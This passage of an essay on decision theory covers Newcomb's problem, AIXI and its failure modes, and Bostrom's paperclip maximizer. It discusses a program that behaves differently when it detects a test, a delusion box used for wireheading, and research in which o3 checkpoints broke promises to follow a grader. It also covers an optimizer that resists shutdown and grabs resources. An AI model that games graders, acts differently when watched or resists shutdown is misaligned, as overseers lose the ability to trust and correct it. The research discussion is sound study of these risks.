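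Someone who takes one box and bets that the predictor was right gains $125 if the predictor expected one box and loses $75 if not. Taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong would have been $50 better in either case, gaining $175 or losing $25. Someone who takes both boxes and bets that the predictor was right could also have done $50 better, by taking one box and betting the other way. So a causal theorist who reasons through the game one step at a time ends up with a plan that another plan was certain to beat. Ahmed argues that if this doesn't refute CDT, the same complaint doesn't refute one-boxing.

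The strangeness of the problem does little to weaken this argument, because the argument relies on adding up payoffs rather than on intuitions about the story. Neal instead objects that a causal theorist who compared whole plans in advance would keep changing their mind, since leaning towards either choice makes the other look better. He argues that no realistic predictor could foresee where this wavering would stop.

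### A predictor who could exist

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, responds to Bermúdez's challenge by describing a predictor without unusual powers. It sorts people into categories, perhaps by birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy. Categories of people differ on average in almost everything, so the proportion of people who take one box almost certainly differs between categories.

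Finding out how often people make each choice requires some dishonesty, because people don't always do what they say they would do. The predictor has to test a sample of people who believe they are playing a real game, and might bribe witnesses to vouch for an accuracy not yet achieved. If the results don't support the advertised accuracy, the predictor advertises a lower figure and tests again, repeating this until the results support the figure.

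In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of people belong to a category in which 5 percent take one box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55 percent do. If the predictor expects everyone in the large category to take two boxes and everyone in the small one to take one, the predictions are right for 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers. The predictor can make these rates equal by expecting a random 14 percent of the large category to take one box, which makes the predictions right for 77 percent of both groups. This accuracy is easily enough for a conflict, since the expected value under EDT is then $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both.

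A player who can work out the prediction before choosing isn't facing Newcomb's problem, however. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT agrees with causal decision theory that she should take both. The theories conflict only if players don't know which category they belong to or don't know how its members tend to choose. Neal proves that, under certain conditions, players who lack this knowledge will be exactly as confident in the prediction as the predictor's advertised accuracy warrants. He accepts that real players, who know a great deal about themselves, might have reasons to think they are exceptions.

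Neal hopes that anyone who pictures such a predictor clearly will take both boxes. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor correctly predicts the choices of 80 percent of the townspeople, perhaps by looking at church membership lists or bowling scores. You don't know which differences matter. Neal argues that if you knew every link between your upbringing and the contents of the box, you would take both boxes whatever those links were, so you should also take both when you don't know them.

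He first gives an easier case. Susan enjoys smoking. In her world, a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Practically everyone agrees that Susan should smoke, which seems to count against EDT because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply that Susan's craving is already evidence of the lesion, and that smoking adds no further evidence.

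To block this reply, Neal supposes that everyone craves cigarettes equally and that the lesion affects how people make decisions. People with the lesion tend to reason like causal theorists, so the decision is the only evidence of who has it. Neal thinks Susan should still smoke, but this verdict is less secure than the one about the original Susan. We can be confident about the original Susan partly because both theories can accept that verdict, which is also why it doesn't favour either. The verdict on the second Susan could favour one theory over the other, but nobody has had practice with a disease whose symptom is a style of reasoning. Neal himself calls the story "rather implausible."

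### One prediction for a whole city

In Neal's next, simpler case, the predictor estimates what share of a city's adults would take one box instead of predicting each player's choice. Every player finds $1,000,000 in the opaque box if more than half would, and nothing if fewer than half would. Players know that 80 percent of the city would make the same choice, but not which choice it is.

A player who considers herself typical, and who begins with no idea which choice is more popular, can treat her own as a clue. If she takes one box, her confidence that the opaque box is full should be

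(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore favours one box, just as it does when the predictor studies each person. But everyone in the city finds the same thing in the opaque box, so each two-boxer leaves with exactly $1,000 more than each one-boxer. Neal concludes that one-boxers cannot defend their choice here by arguing that one-boxers end up richer.

A one-boxer could answer that Neal has counted only one city. Suppose there are two cities, each with 1,000 players, and a player doesn't know which she lives in.

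| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| City where 80% take one box | 800 people with $1,000,000 each | 200 people with $1,001,000 each |
| City where 20% take one box | 200 people with nothing | 800 people with $1,000 each |
| Average over both cities | $800,000 | $201,000 |

Two-boxers do better within each city, but one-boxers do better overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Neal discusses a similar case with groups of embezzlers, and replies that nobody can choose their group.

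Everyday experience gives Neal some support. Suppose a drug slightly slows recovery in both strong and weak patients, but strong patients take it more often. People who take the drug will then recover faster on average, but no sensible doctor would prescribe it. The doctor compares patients of equal strength, just as Neal compares people in the same city. A one-boxer can reply that the doctor learns nothing new about a patient's strength by prescribing the drug, whereas a player's own choice is her only clue about which city she lives in. This difference is real, but it isn't obvious why it should change which comparison matters.

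John Pollock imagined another version in which the predictor relies on a gene and a player can take a test to learn which variant she has before choosing. Pollock thought that once she knows, she should obviously take both boxes whichever variant she has, so she should take both even without the test. Ahmed disagrees and thinks it can be rational to take one box before the test and both after it, because her choice would be evidence about the box's contents only before the test. Assuming from the start that this difference is irrelevant would mean assuming that EDT is false.

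Ahmed's position is consistent, but it has the awkward consequence that a player should refuse the test even if it is free. If the two variants are equally common, a player who takes the test and then both boxes can expect $501,000 on average. If she skips the test and takes one box, and the predictor is right 80 percent of the time, her choice is worth $800,000 according to EDT. In everyday life it would be odd to refuse free information about a choice one is about to make. This ordinary judgment counts in favour of CDT, although a committed one-boxer can reply that ordinary information doesn't take away the chance of good news.

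Neal's concrete cases have shifted the disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to a more useful question, though they haven't resolved it. The two sides can agree about how the predictor works, what the probabilities are and who gets what, and still disagree about which average should guide a choice. They can argue about that using medical records and free tests, which people know how to think about, rather than their feelings about an uncanny being.

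### When prediction is nearly perfect

The almost infallible predictor of the usual story couldn't rely on sorting people into categories, because someone's choice might depend on a memory that happens to surface or a pencil that happens to break. Neal argues that to be right 99.99 percent of the time, the predictor would have to measure the player's brain in great detail and simulate the player thinking in that room. According to functionalism, a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If that is true, the simulated player would also be conscious, and the player couldn't tell whether they were the simulation or the original.

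This changes what CDT recommends. If you are the original, taking only the opaque box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box for the original. Neal assumes that you would want the original to have the money, and that you are equally likely to be either. The expected gain from taking one box is then

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

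Taking only one box is better as long as the chance that you are the simulation is greater than 1 in 1,001.

Neal had sketched this argument twenty years earlier in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), where he warned against accepting a fantastic assumption and then reasoning from ordinary facts that the assumption makes false. He accused defenders of Searle's Chinese room argument of doing this. When critics said that the whole room might understand Chinese, the defenders asked them to imagine someone who had memorized all the rules, and found it absurd that this person's head could contain a second mind. But such a person would need at least a billion times the speed and memory of anyone who follows rules consciously, so we can't rely on what psychiatrists know about ordinary heads. In Newcomb's problem, readers likewise accept that the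 predictor has astonishing powers but still assume that they know who and where they are.

The right choice with a nearly perfect predictor therefore depends on questions that intuitions about the boxes can't settle, such as whether a simulation of you would have experiences. If functionalism is false and the simulation has no experiences, you know you aren't the simulation, and Neal would treat the case like prediction by categories and take both boxes. He also allows that such a simulation may be impossible. Someone who feels strongly that they should take one box may be right, but they probably couldn't have given the correct reason.

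Intuition is even less help when the details change slightly. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and predicts the majority result, and the players can choose at random. Neal calculates that they do best by taking one box with a probability of about 99.98 percent, which earns them eight cents more on average than always taking one.

### Choosing what a calculation will produce

Functional decision theory also favours taking one box, but it doesn't require players to wonder whether they are simulations. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that people should treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome, given that it may also determine what happens elsewhere. Two working calculators both give 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, an accurate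 predictor has in effect computed the same function as the player. The player therefore only compares taking one box that is probably full with taking both when the opaque one is probably empty. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000.

EDT gives the same advice as functional decision theory in this case, but the two theories can differ about smoking. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. Functional decision theory recommends smoking because the lesion, unlike the predictor, doesn't model anyone's decision. A simple form of EDT recommends refraining. Followers of functional decision theory therefore act on the common verdict about smoking and still get the million.

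Yudkowsky and Soares use promises to show that a predictor differs from a lesion. A causal theorist would sign a binding contract to take one box if she could do so before the predictor examined her, because signing would cause the predictor to fill the box. She wouldn't sign a contract to give up smoking, because that wouldn't affect the lesion.

Causal theorists often say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a game can be unfair in this way. For example, a game could pay only people who choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but this wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to decide. Newcomb's predictor, however, pays people according to what they will choose, however they decide, so anyone who predictably takes one box can win. A causal theorist can still answer that predictably taking one box helps people before the prediction,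 but that afterward its only effect is to lose them $1,000.

Neal doubts that functional decision theory is needed. A predictor who sorts players into categories doesn't carry out the player's own calculation. If the theory recommends two boxes in that case, its followers will usually end up with $1,000, just like followers of causal decision theory. If it recommends one box, they must suppose that the strangers in the predictor's sample would have chosen differently if their own decision function had given a different output, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical." If the predictor runs a conscious simulation of the player, causal decision theory already recommends one box. Functional decision theory would have an advantage only if a predictor could follow a player's reasoning closely without creating another conscious player.

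People applying the theory must also imagine a fixed function giving an output that it may not give, which is like imagining that a correct sum has a different answer. We can do this in a limited way, as when someone checking a bill says that if the total were $80, the shop would have overcharged her. But people rarely have to decide what else would be different if a sum had a different answer, so their intuitions about this deserve little weight.

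### Predicting a program

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, calls it an unsolved scientific question whether physics limits how well an outsider can scan, copy and predict a human brain. Quantum mechanics forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so a perfect predictor of human beings may be impossible if people's choices depend on such fine detail rather than only on coarser features of the brain.

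Digital computers don't raise this difficulty, because engineers design them so that their contents can be copied. Neal points out that a predictor could copy an artificial intelligence, run the copy on a faster machine and see what it chooses. The prediction would be perfect if the program's surroundings were also artificial and the copy received exactly the same inputs. It could fail if the program received images from a camera pointed at the outside world or random numbers from a physical source. But programmers run programs with known inputs every day to see what they will do. They can also predict what a short program will do by reading it, and nobody would think that reading it creates a second conscious player.

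A perfect predictor, the strangest part of Newcomb's problem, is therefore quite ordinary when the player is a program. Someone writing a program to play the game who knows that the predictor will test a copy first should clearly write one that takes a single box. This follows even from CDT, because writing that program causes the predictor to fill the box. The choice requires no special insight into rationality, since it is much like setting an alarm clock, where a person sets up a device now to get a result later.

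Knowing which program is most profitable to write doesn't settle what that program should do if it can think again once the box is full. A causal theorist can say that the most profitable program is one that will later choose irrationally. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a theory with this consequence misunderstands rational choice. People have plenty of practice judging which machines are useful, but very little judging whether a machine is rational to do what made it useful.

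Neal thinks the right answer for an artificial intelligence may differ from the right answer for a person. He is unsure whether a program and an identical copy, running in identical surroundings, would be two conscious beings or one. He asks the same about a single computer that performs every operation twice to catch errors. If there is only one being, it may not make sense to ask which one you are.

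However, at least part of the answer may not depend on consciousness. Suppose a program is meant to win money for its owner, and its inputs don't show whether it is being tested or playing for real. It can calculate the effects of its choice in each kind of run and weigh them as Neal does, and it will take one box unless it assigns a test an extremely low probability. If it could detect the test, it could take one box then and both boxes later, and its owner would collect $1,001,000, but the predictor would have been wrong.

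## Idealized agents such as AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a standard for general intelligence, an agent that could start with no knowledge of its surroundings and still do well in them. No computer can run AIXI, so nobody can find out what it will choose by running it. As a test of intuition, it has one advantage over Parfit's traveller because its definition is exact. Researchers can prove what follows from that definition, and some of their results contradict what seemed obvious.

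### How AIXI chooses

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know what is producing these percepts, so it considers every program that could produce them by reading its actions and printing percepts in response. Call the actions a₁, a₂ and so on up to a last step m, and the percepts e₁, e₂ and so on. If AIXI takes the actions a₁…aₘ, the weight it gives to receiving the percepts e₁…eₘ is

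ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with e₁…eₘ when its input is a₁…aₘ, so it excludes any program that printed a wrong percept at an earlier step. The length of p in bits is ℓ(p), and each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations of the percepts count for more.

At step t, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ),

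where r stands for the reward at each step. Each max covers the actions available at one step, from t to m, and the Σ after it covers the percepts that might follow. "Arg max" picks out the action with the largest total. In other words, AIXI works out how much reward it can expect after each action, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the formula in essentially this form. Other versions count later rewards for less.

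Suppose only two programs are left, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to sum to 1. Action a gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is true and 0 otherwise. Action b gives a reward of 5 if the longer program is true and 0 otherwise. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for a and 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for b. AIXI therefore takes b, although it will probably receive no reward.

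With two steps left, AIXI also takes account of what it will learn. If it tries b first and gets nothing, the shorter program must be the true one, and AIXI can get 1 by taking a. If b gives 5, AIXI can take b again. Starting with b has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, while starting with a has an expected total reward of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and AIXI's definition does not determine which language to use. In a language where the longer program needed 6 bits, the weights would be 8/9 and 1/9. With one step left, a would be worth 0.89 and b only 0.56, so AIXI would choose a.

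### Why the choice of language seemed harmless

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used similar weights for a simpler task, predicting the next item in a sequence. For that task, the choice of programming language hardly matters. A program written in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the program, so changing the language adds at most a fixed amount to any program's length. For sequences that follow a definite computable rule, a predictor with a poor language makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

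One might expect AIXI to catch up too, because it uses the same kind of weights and keeps receiving new percepts, and because a single step revealed the true program in the two-program example.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that this expectation is wrong. They started with any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left button. A policy is a rule for what to do after any history of actions and percepts. They then described an environment that gives the same percepts as AIXI's ordinary mixture of candidate environments for as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, it gets no reward forever, which they call hell.

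This environment gets a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture gets ε/2, where ε is a small number. While AIXI follows the policy, the two predict the same percepts, so its observations can't shift weight from one to the other. Their weights, rescaled to add up to 1, stay at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. AIXI is 99 percent confident that pressing any other button leads to hell. Pressing another button is therefore worth at most 0.0099, even if the ordinary mixture predicts the highest possible reward forever afterwards. AIXI will keep pressing the left button as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.01 per step on average. Leike and Hutter call a set of weights like this a dogmatic prior.

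With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can do worse than chance on very simple tasks. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and its prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will average 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2.

AIXI fails here even though, as Hutter had proved, its estimate of how much reward its own policy will earn becomes accurate as it follows that policy. It may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Like the judge who went by smell, AIXI can have an excellent record in situations where two hypotheses agree and still be wrong about the results of actions it hasn't taken.

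In another construction by Leike and Hutter, every action looks equally good. Suppose the language contains a twin of each program in the earlier example, with the same length but with a and b swapped. The four programs now have weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and each action is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.9. Leike and Hutter show how to do the same for all programs over any fixed number of steps, so that an AIXI with a limited lifetime has no reason to prefer one action to another. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior for AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, that stops it from acting at all.

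### Praise that applies to everyone

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, including doing nothing. Any policy and its rival must first act differently at some moment. Some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever after to an agent that acts as the policy does at that moment, and 0 forever after to any other agent. The rival does worse there, so it can't do at least as well in every environment.

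In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI also gets the highest possible score on this measure if AIXI and the measure use the same programming language. If they use different languages, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. For some choices of the measure's language, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

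These results came from proofs and didn't require running AIXI. The proofs corrected the expectation that the choice of language wouldn't matter, much as proofs correct mathematicians' intuitions about infinite sets. Before the proofs existed, that expectation rested only on an analogy with prediction. People have no experience of agents that consider every program, but they can work out whether the language matters from simpler judgments, and anyone who doubts the proofs can check each step. The question therefore isn't exotic, in the sense defined earlier, for people who can follow the proofs.

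The theorems prove that bad languages exist, but they don't show that anyone would choose one. Leike and Hutter say that the languages in their proofs should count as unnatural, but they have no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require short translators to and from some standard language, but this leaves open which language should be standard. The dogmatic language can also have a very short translator in one direction. When ε is 0.01, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits to run in it.

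Researchers can reduce the problem by making an agent explore more. One such agent, BayesExp, eventually approaches the best achievable reward on average, whatever language it uses, but it must take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, since once it is stuck there, the best achievable reward is whatever the trap gives. Leike and Hutter conclude that no important optimality result for AIXI remains that doesn't depend on the choice of language, although they allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

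### An agent outside its own world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't inside the game. AIXI can give some weight to the possibility that its percepts will stop, which one can think of as dying. But it is defined as if it will go on choosing the best action for as long as the game lasts. It can't account for someone who might open its casing and change how it chooses.

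Real agents are part of the world they reason about, and researchers study the resulting problems under the name "embedded agency". A robot's battery, memory and calculations are physical, so other events can affect them. A real agent also has limited time to think, while AIXI must add up infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing anything.

AIXI also can't represent itself correctly. It considers only environments that a program could approximate, and no program can approximate AIXI in the required way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore doesn't consider any world that contains a second AIXI. If two AIXIs played rock, paper, scissors, each would look for a program that behaves like its opponent, but such a program might not exist.

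Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct repair for these limitations, which they call joint AIXI. It treats its actions and percepts as a single sequence and tries to predict both by the same rules. It may seem obvious that an agent with these limitations would fail in the real world, even with a simple repair. Wyeth and Hutter write that people usually assumed joint AIXI wouldn't work, but hadn't proved it.

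Wyeth and Hutter's own results are mixed. In one example, each reward repeats the action that came before it, 0 or 1. People would soon notice this pattern, but if joint AIXI takes a certain sequence of actions, it never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will fit the pattern. However, no program can generate that sequence, and joint AIXI might never take those actions. When Wyeth and Hutter adjust the probabilities so that they add up to 1, joint AIXI does learn to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Nobody yet knows whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

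Joint AIXI also differs from AIXI in that it treats its own action as evidence about which world it is in, as a follower of EDT does in Newcomb's problem. A change meant to put the agent inside its world can therefore change which decision theory it follows.

A more developed approach gives AIXI a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. The resulting agent is one of the things it can consider, so it can reason about agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this version, partly because a program could approximate it better and better over time. But it still has unlimited computation, and they say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself.

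Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring have gone furthest in treating the agent as part of its world. In their most extreme model, an agent is just some of the bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world. This seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it makes a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. It is therefore harder to prove things about the realistic agent than about the idealized one, and we again have to rely more on intuition.

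### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered agents closely modelled on AIXI that can change their own inputs using a device they called a delusion box. For example, a cleaning robot that receives a reward of 0.7 whenever the room is clean could use a delusion box to make its reward signal read 1 whatever the room looks like.

AIXI's formula adds up the rewards that arrive as input and has no term for whether the room is clean. If AIXI knows how the box works and nothing else is at stake, using the box is worth 1 per step and cleaning is worth 0.7. LessWrong's entry *delusion box* concludes more generally that a reinforcement-learning agent with this kind of utility function would replace its input with whatever input gives the maximum reward, regardless of what happened outside.

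AIXI could understand that the signal no longer means anything and still use the box, since nothing in its formula gives it a reason to care. Some people find this hard to believe of a very intelligent agent. People are used to agents who want things in the world, and many people refuse Nozick's experience machine because they want such things themselves. Their judgment about what an intelligent agent would want is therefore a poor guide to AIXI.

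But AIXI would not use the box under every prior. A computer could follow the policy "Clean the room and never touch the box", so by Leike and Hutter's theorem, there is a language in which AIXI sticks to it for as long as it expects cleaning to earn more than ε. This version of AIXI would be almost certain that touching the box leads to hell. The usual conclusion that AIXI would use the box therefore needs a further premise about its prior, which is easy to overlook when imagining an all-knowing machine.

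### From a formula to a trained model

Suppose we had proved exactly what AIXI would do if it used a sensible language and had access to a delusion box. Would we learn anything from the proof about the AI systems people actually build?

Some AI safety researchers have long doubted that the limiting case of perfect intelligence is informative. They suspect that intelligence is more like biological fitness than like momentum, which physicists can define precisely. Biologists rely on the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for how fit a particular animal is, and it isn't clear that the idea of a perfectly fit animal makes sense. Other researchers reply that evolutionary theory is still very useful, and that one can start with an ideal reasoner and gradually add the limits that real ones face.

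A second doubt is that AIXI is defined as a reward maximizer, but a neural network trained by reinforcement learning is not. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that whatever led to high reward becomes more likely. A robot rewarded for putting litter in a bin may develop habits of noticing and picking up litter without ever representing the reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but people who use contraception aren't pursuing that goal.

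This is a good objection to inferring from the word "reward" that a trained system must want reward, but it doesn't show that no trained system will. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so some of them may already produce thoughts about what would score well. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen those thoughts, just as it could strengthen a habit of noticing litter.

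Seeking reward is also different from finding a solution that nobody intended. A model that passes a test by copying the expected answers into its code has cheated, but it may only have a habit of making tests pass. To test whether a model acts on its beliefs about what will be rewarded, we have to change those beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

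In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking in models from OpenAI. They count a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader, an automated process that scores its output, rewards affect its behaviour. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that follows its developers' intentions. To tell them apart, the researchers had to separate what the grader rewards from what the developers want, just as philosophers' invented cases separate things that normally go together.

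Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who value honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The researchers used training rather than stating the preferences in the instructions, because the model might not have believed them or might have realized it was being tested. In some versions, the preferences concerned something trivial, such as which of two equivalent ways to write a program loop is better.

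They applied this method to checkpoints of o3, a reasoning model. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training, and these came from a run aimed at improving the model's abilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
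|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later checkpoint responded far more to what the documents said about the grader. Its honesty in the second condition seems to have depended largely on the belief that honesty would be rewarded. However, the figures don't cleanly measure how often each checkpoint would break a promise in normal use, because both sets of documents made promise-breaking much less common in the earlier checkpoint than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest, whichever set it read.

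The results for trivial preferences were similar. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader over users or developers grew during training. Its preference between two other parties that the documents set against each other changed comparatively little. This suggests that the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to anything it had read in the documents.

Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Opposite beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 33 percentage points on average. The shift was 86 points after training that taught the model to cheat on tests.

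Reading what models write while they reason is less informative. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two main o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but ended with an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. Some models also recognize this kind of evaluation. In one example, gpt-5.5 took a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and followed the user. It may have done so because it cares about users or because it expected to be graded on siding with them.

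In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. One course project on a different model doesn't undermine the results for o3, but it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces the effect.

None of this shows that o3 is like AIXI. AIXI compares every possible plan and takes the one with the highest expected reward, while the o3 checkpoints only had to choose between two options when beliefs about the grader favored one of them. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to achieve something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. That model might ignore a delusion box that didn't serve its real aim. Even so, the experiment provides an estimate of how much a particular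 model's beliefs about reward affect what it does, which thinking about AIXI could not provide.

### How a habit spreads during training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread, also describes reinforcement learning in language models. In the equation's simplest form, a trait becomes more common if answers with that trait earn more reward than average.

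Suppose a model mentions its grader in half its answers, which earn 0.7 on average, while the others earn 0.5. Imagine a simplified form of training that makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward. The share of answers that mention the grader then rises from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 58 percent.

The Price equation gives the same increase. The covariance between mentioning the grader and earning reward is 0.05, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.6 gives about 0.08.

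These figures don't depend on why answers that mention the grader do better. Thinking about the grader may help, or the model may tend to mention it in longer, more careful answers that are rewarded for their care. Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for cases where training makes a trait more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. Because of hitchhiking, a rise in talk about graders is weak evidence that a model is seeking reward. The experiment with opposite beliefs is better evidence because it tests whether the beliefs make a difference.

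*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure separately the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause of an unwanted trait. The researchers have tested it on several models and training methods. Debates about whether training produces reward-seekers have mostly relied on verbal arguments, and whether people found them persuasive depended on how they imagined training. Measuring the pressures at least allows the two sides to make different numerical predictions.

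*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue for one such prediction, that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model trains on twenty kinds of task. A habit that helps only with sorting lists gets stronger in one of them, but a habit of asking what the grader will reward might help in all twenty. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is diverse enough.

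This is a hypothesis, and the effect could be smaller if thinking about the grader takes effort or often leads to wrong guesses. It might help explain why o3 and Olmo 3 gave different results, but so might differences in the amount of training or in the models themselves. Researchers could test it by giving copies of one model the same amount of reinforcement learning, some on narrow tasks and others on varied ones, and then teaching each copy opposite beliefs about its grader.

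## Superintelligent optimizers

AIXI's formula works the same way whatever the reward signal measures. AIXI would plan equally well to cure patients if the signal counted cured patients or to make paperclips if it counted paperclips. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a superintelligent optimizer whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

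### The paperclip maximizer

In the story, well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing the machine's goals. The machine then turns the Earth, and later more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It harms people because they are made of useful material and might try to stop it, not because it has a grudge against them.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that such a machine "seems perfectly possible", a judgment about an imagined case, without argument. Bostrom (2012) later argued for two claims in *The Superintelligent Will*. One is the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan needs a goal, but it works the same way whatever the goal is. Parfit's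 man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational, but he could plan his week flawlessly, so he needn't be unintelligent in this sense.

The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These goals include surviving, keeping one's current final goals, and acquiring better technology and more resources.

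Suppose the machine expects to make a million more paperclips if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. By using up material for 1,000 paperclips, it can raise its chance of staying on from 50 to 51 percent. This adds 10,000 paperclips on average, more than the 1,000 it gives up, so the machine does it. The result is the same if we replace paperclips with digits of pi or cured patients, but not if the machine's goal includes switching off when asked. Bostrom claims only that the thesis holds for a wide range of goals and situations.

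A modest goal isn't obviously safer. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it is 99.99 percent sure that it has made them correctly, another check might make it 99.999 percent sure. If checking uses up nothing the machine values, it will keep checking, and acquiring resources to check with, forever. But if its goal included even a tiny fixed penalty for each check, it would eventually stop, so a small change in the imagined goal can reverse the conclusion.

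The steps from a clever machine to a disaster have different kinds of support.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Planning ability can serve any goal | An argument from what planning is |
| A machine could surpass people at nearly everything and still pursue only paperclips | Partly an argument, partly a verdict about the imagined machine |
| It would protect its goal from change | An argument, if it has one clear top goal |
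| It would seek resources and avoid shutdown | An argument, for many goals and situations |
| Its best plan would destroy humanity | Guesses about its technology and its rivals |
| People are likely to build such a machine | Neither thesis |

The second step is easy to confuse with the first. In 2003, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as something vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". It is clear enough that a planning program can serve any goal, but less clear that something wiser than any human could want only paperclips.

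The last step needs a different kind of evidence. Bostrom says in a note that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals, then relying on a much stronger claim about the machines that companies will probably make.

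### Which questions about it are exotic

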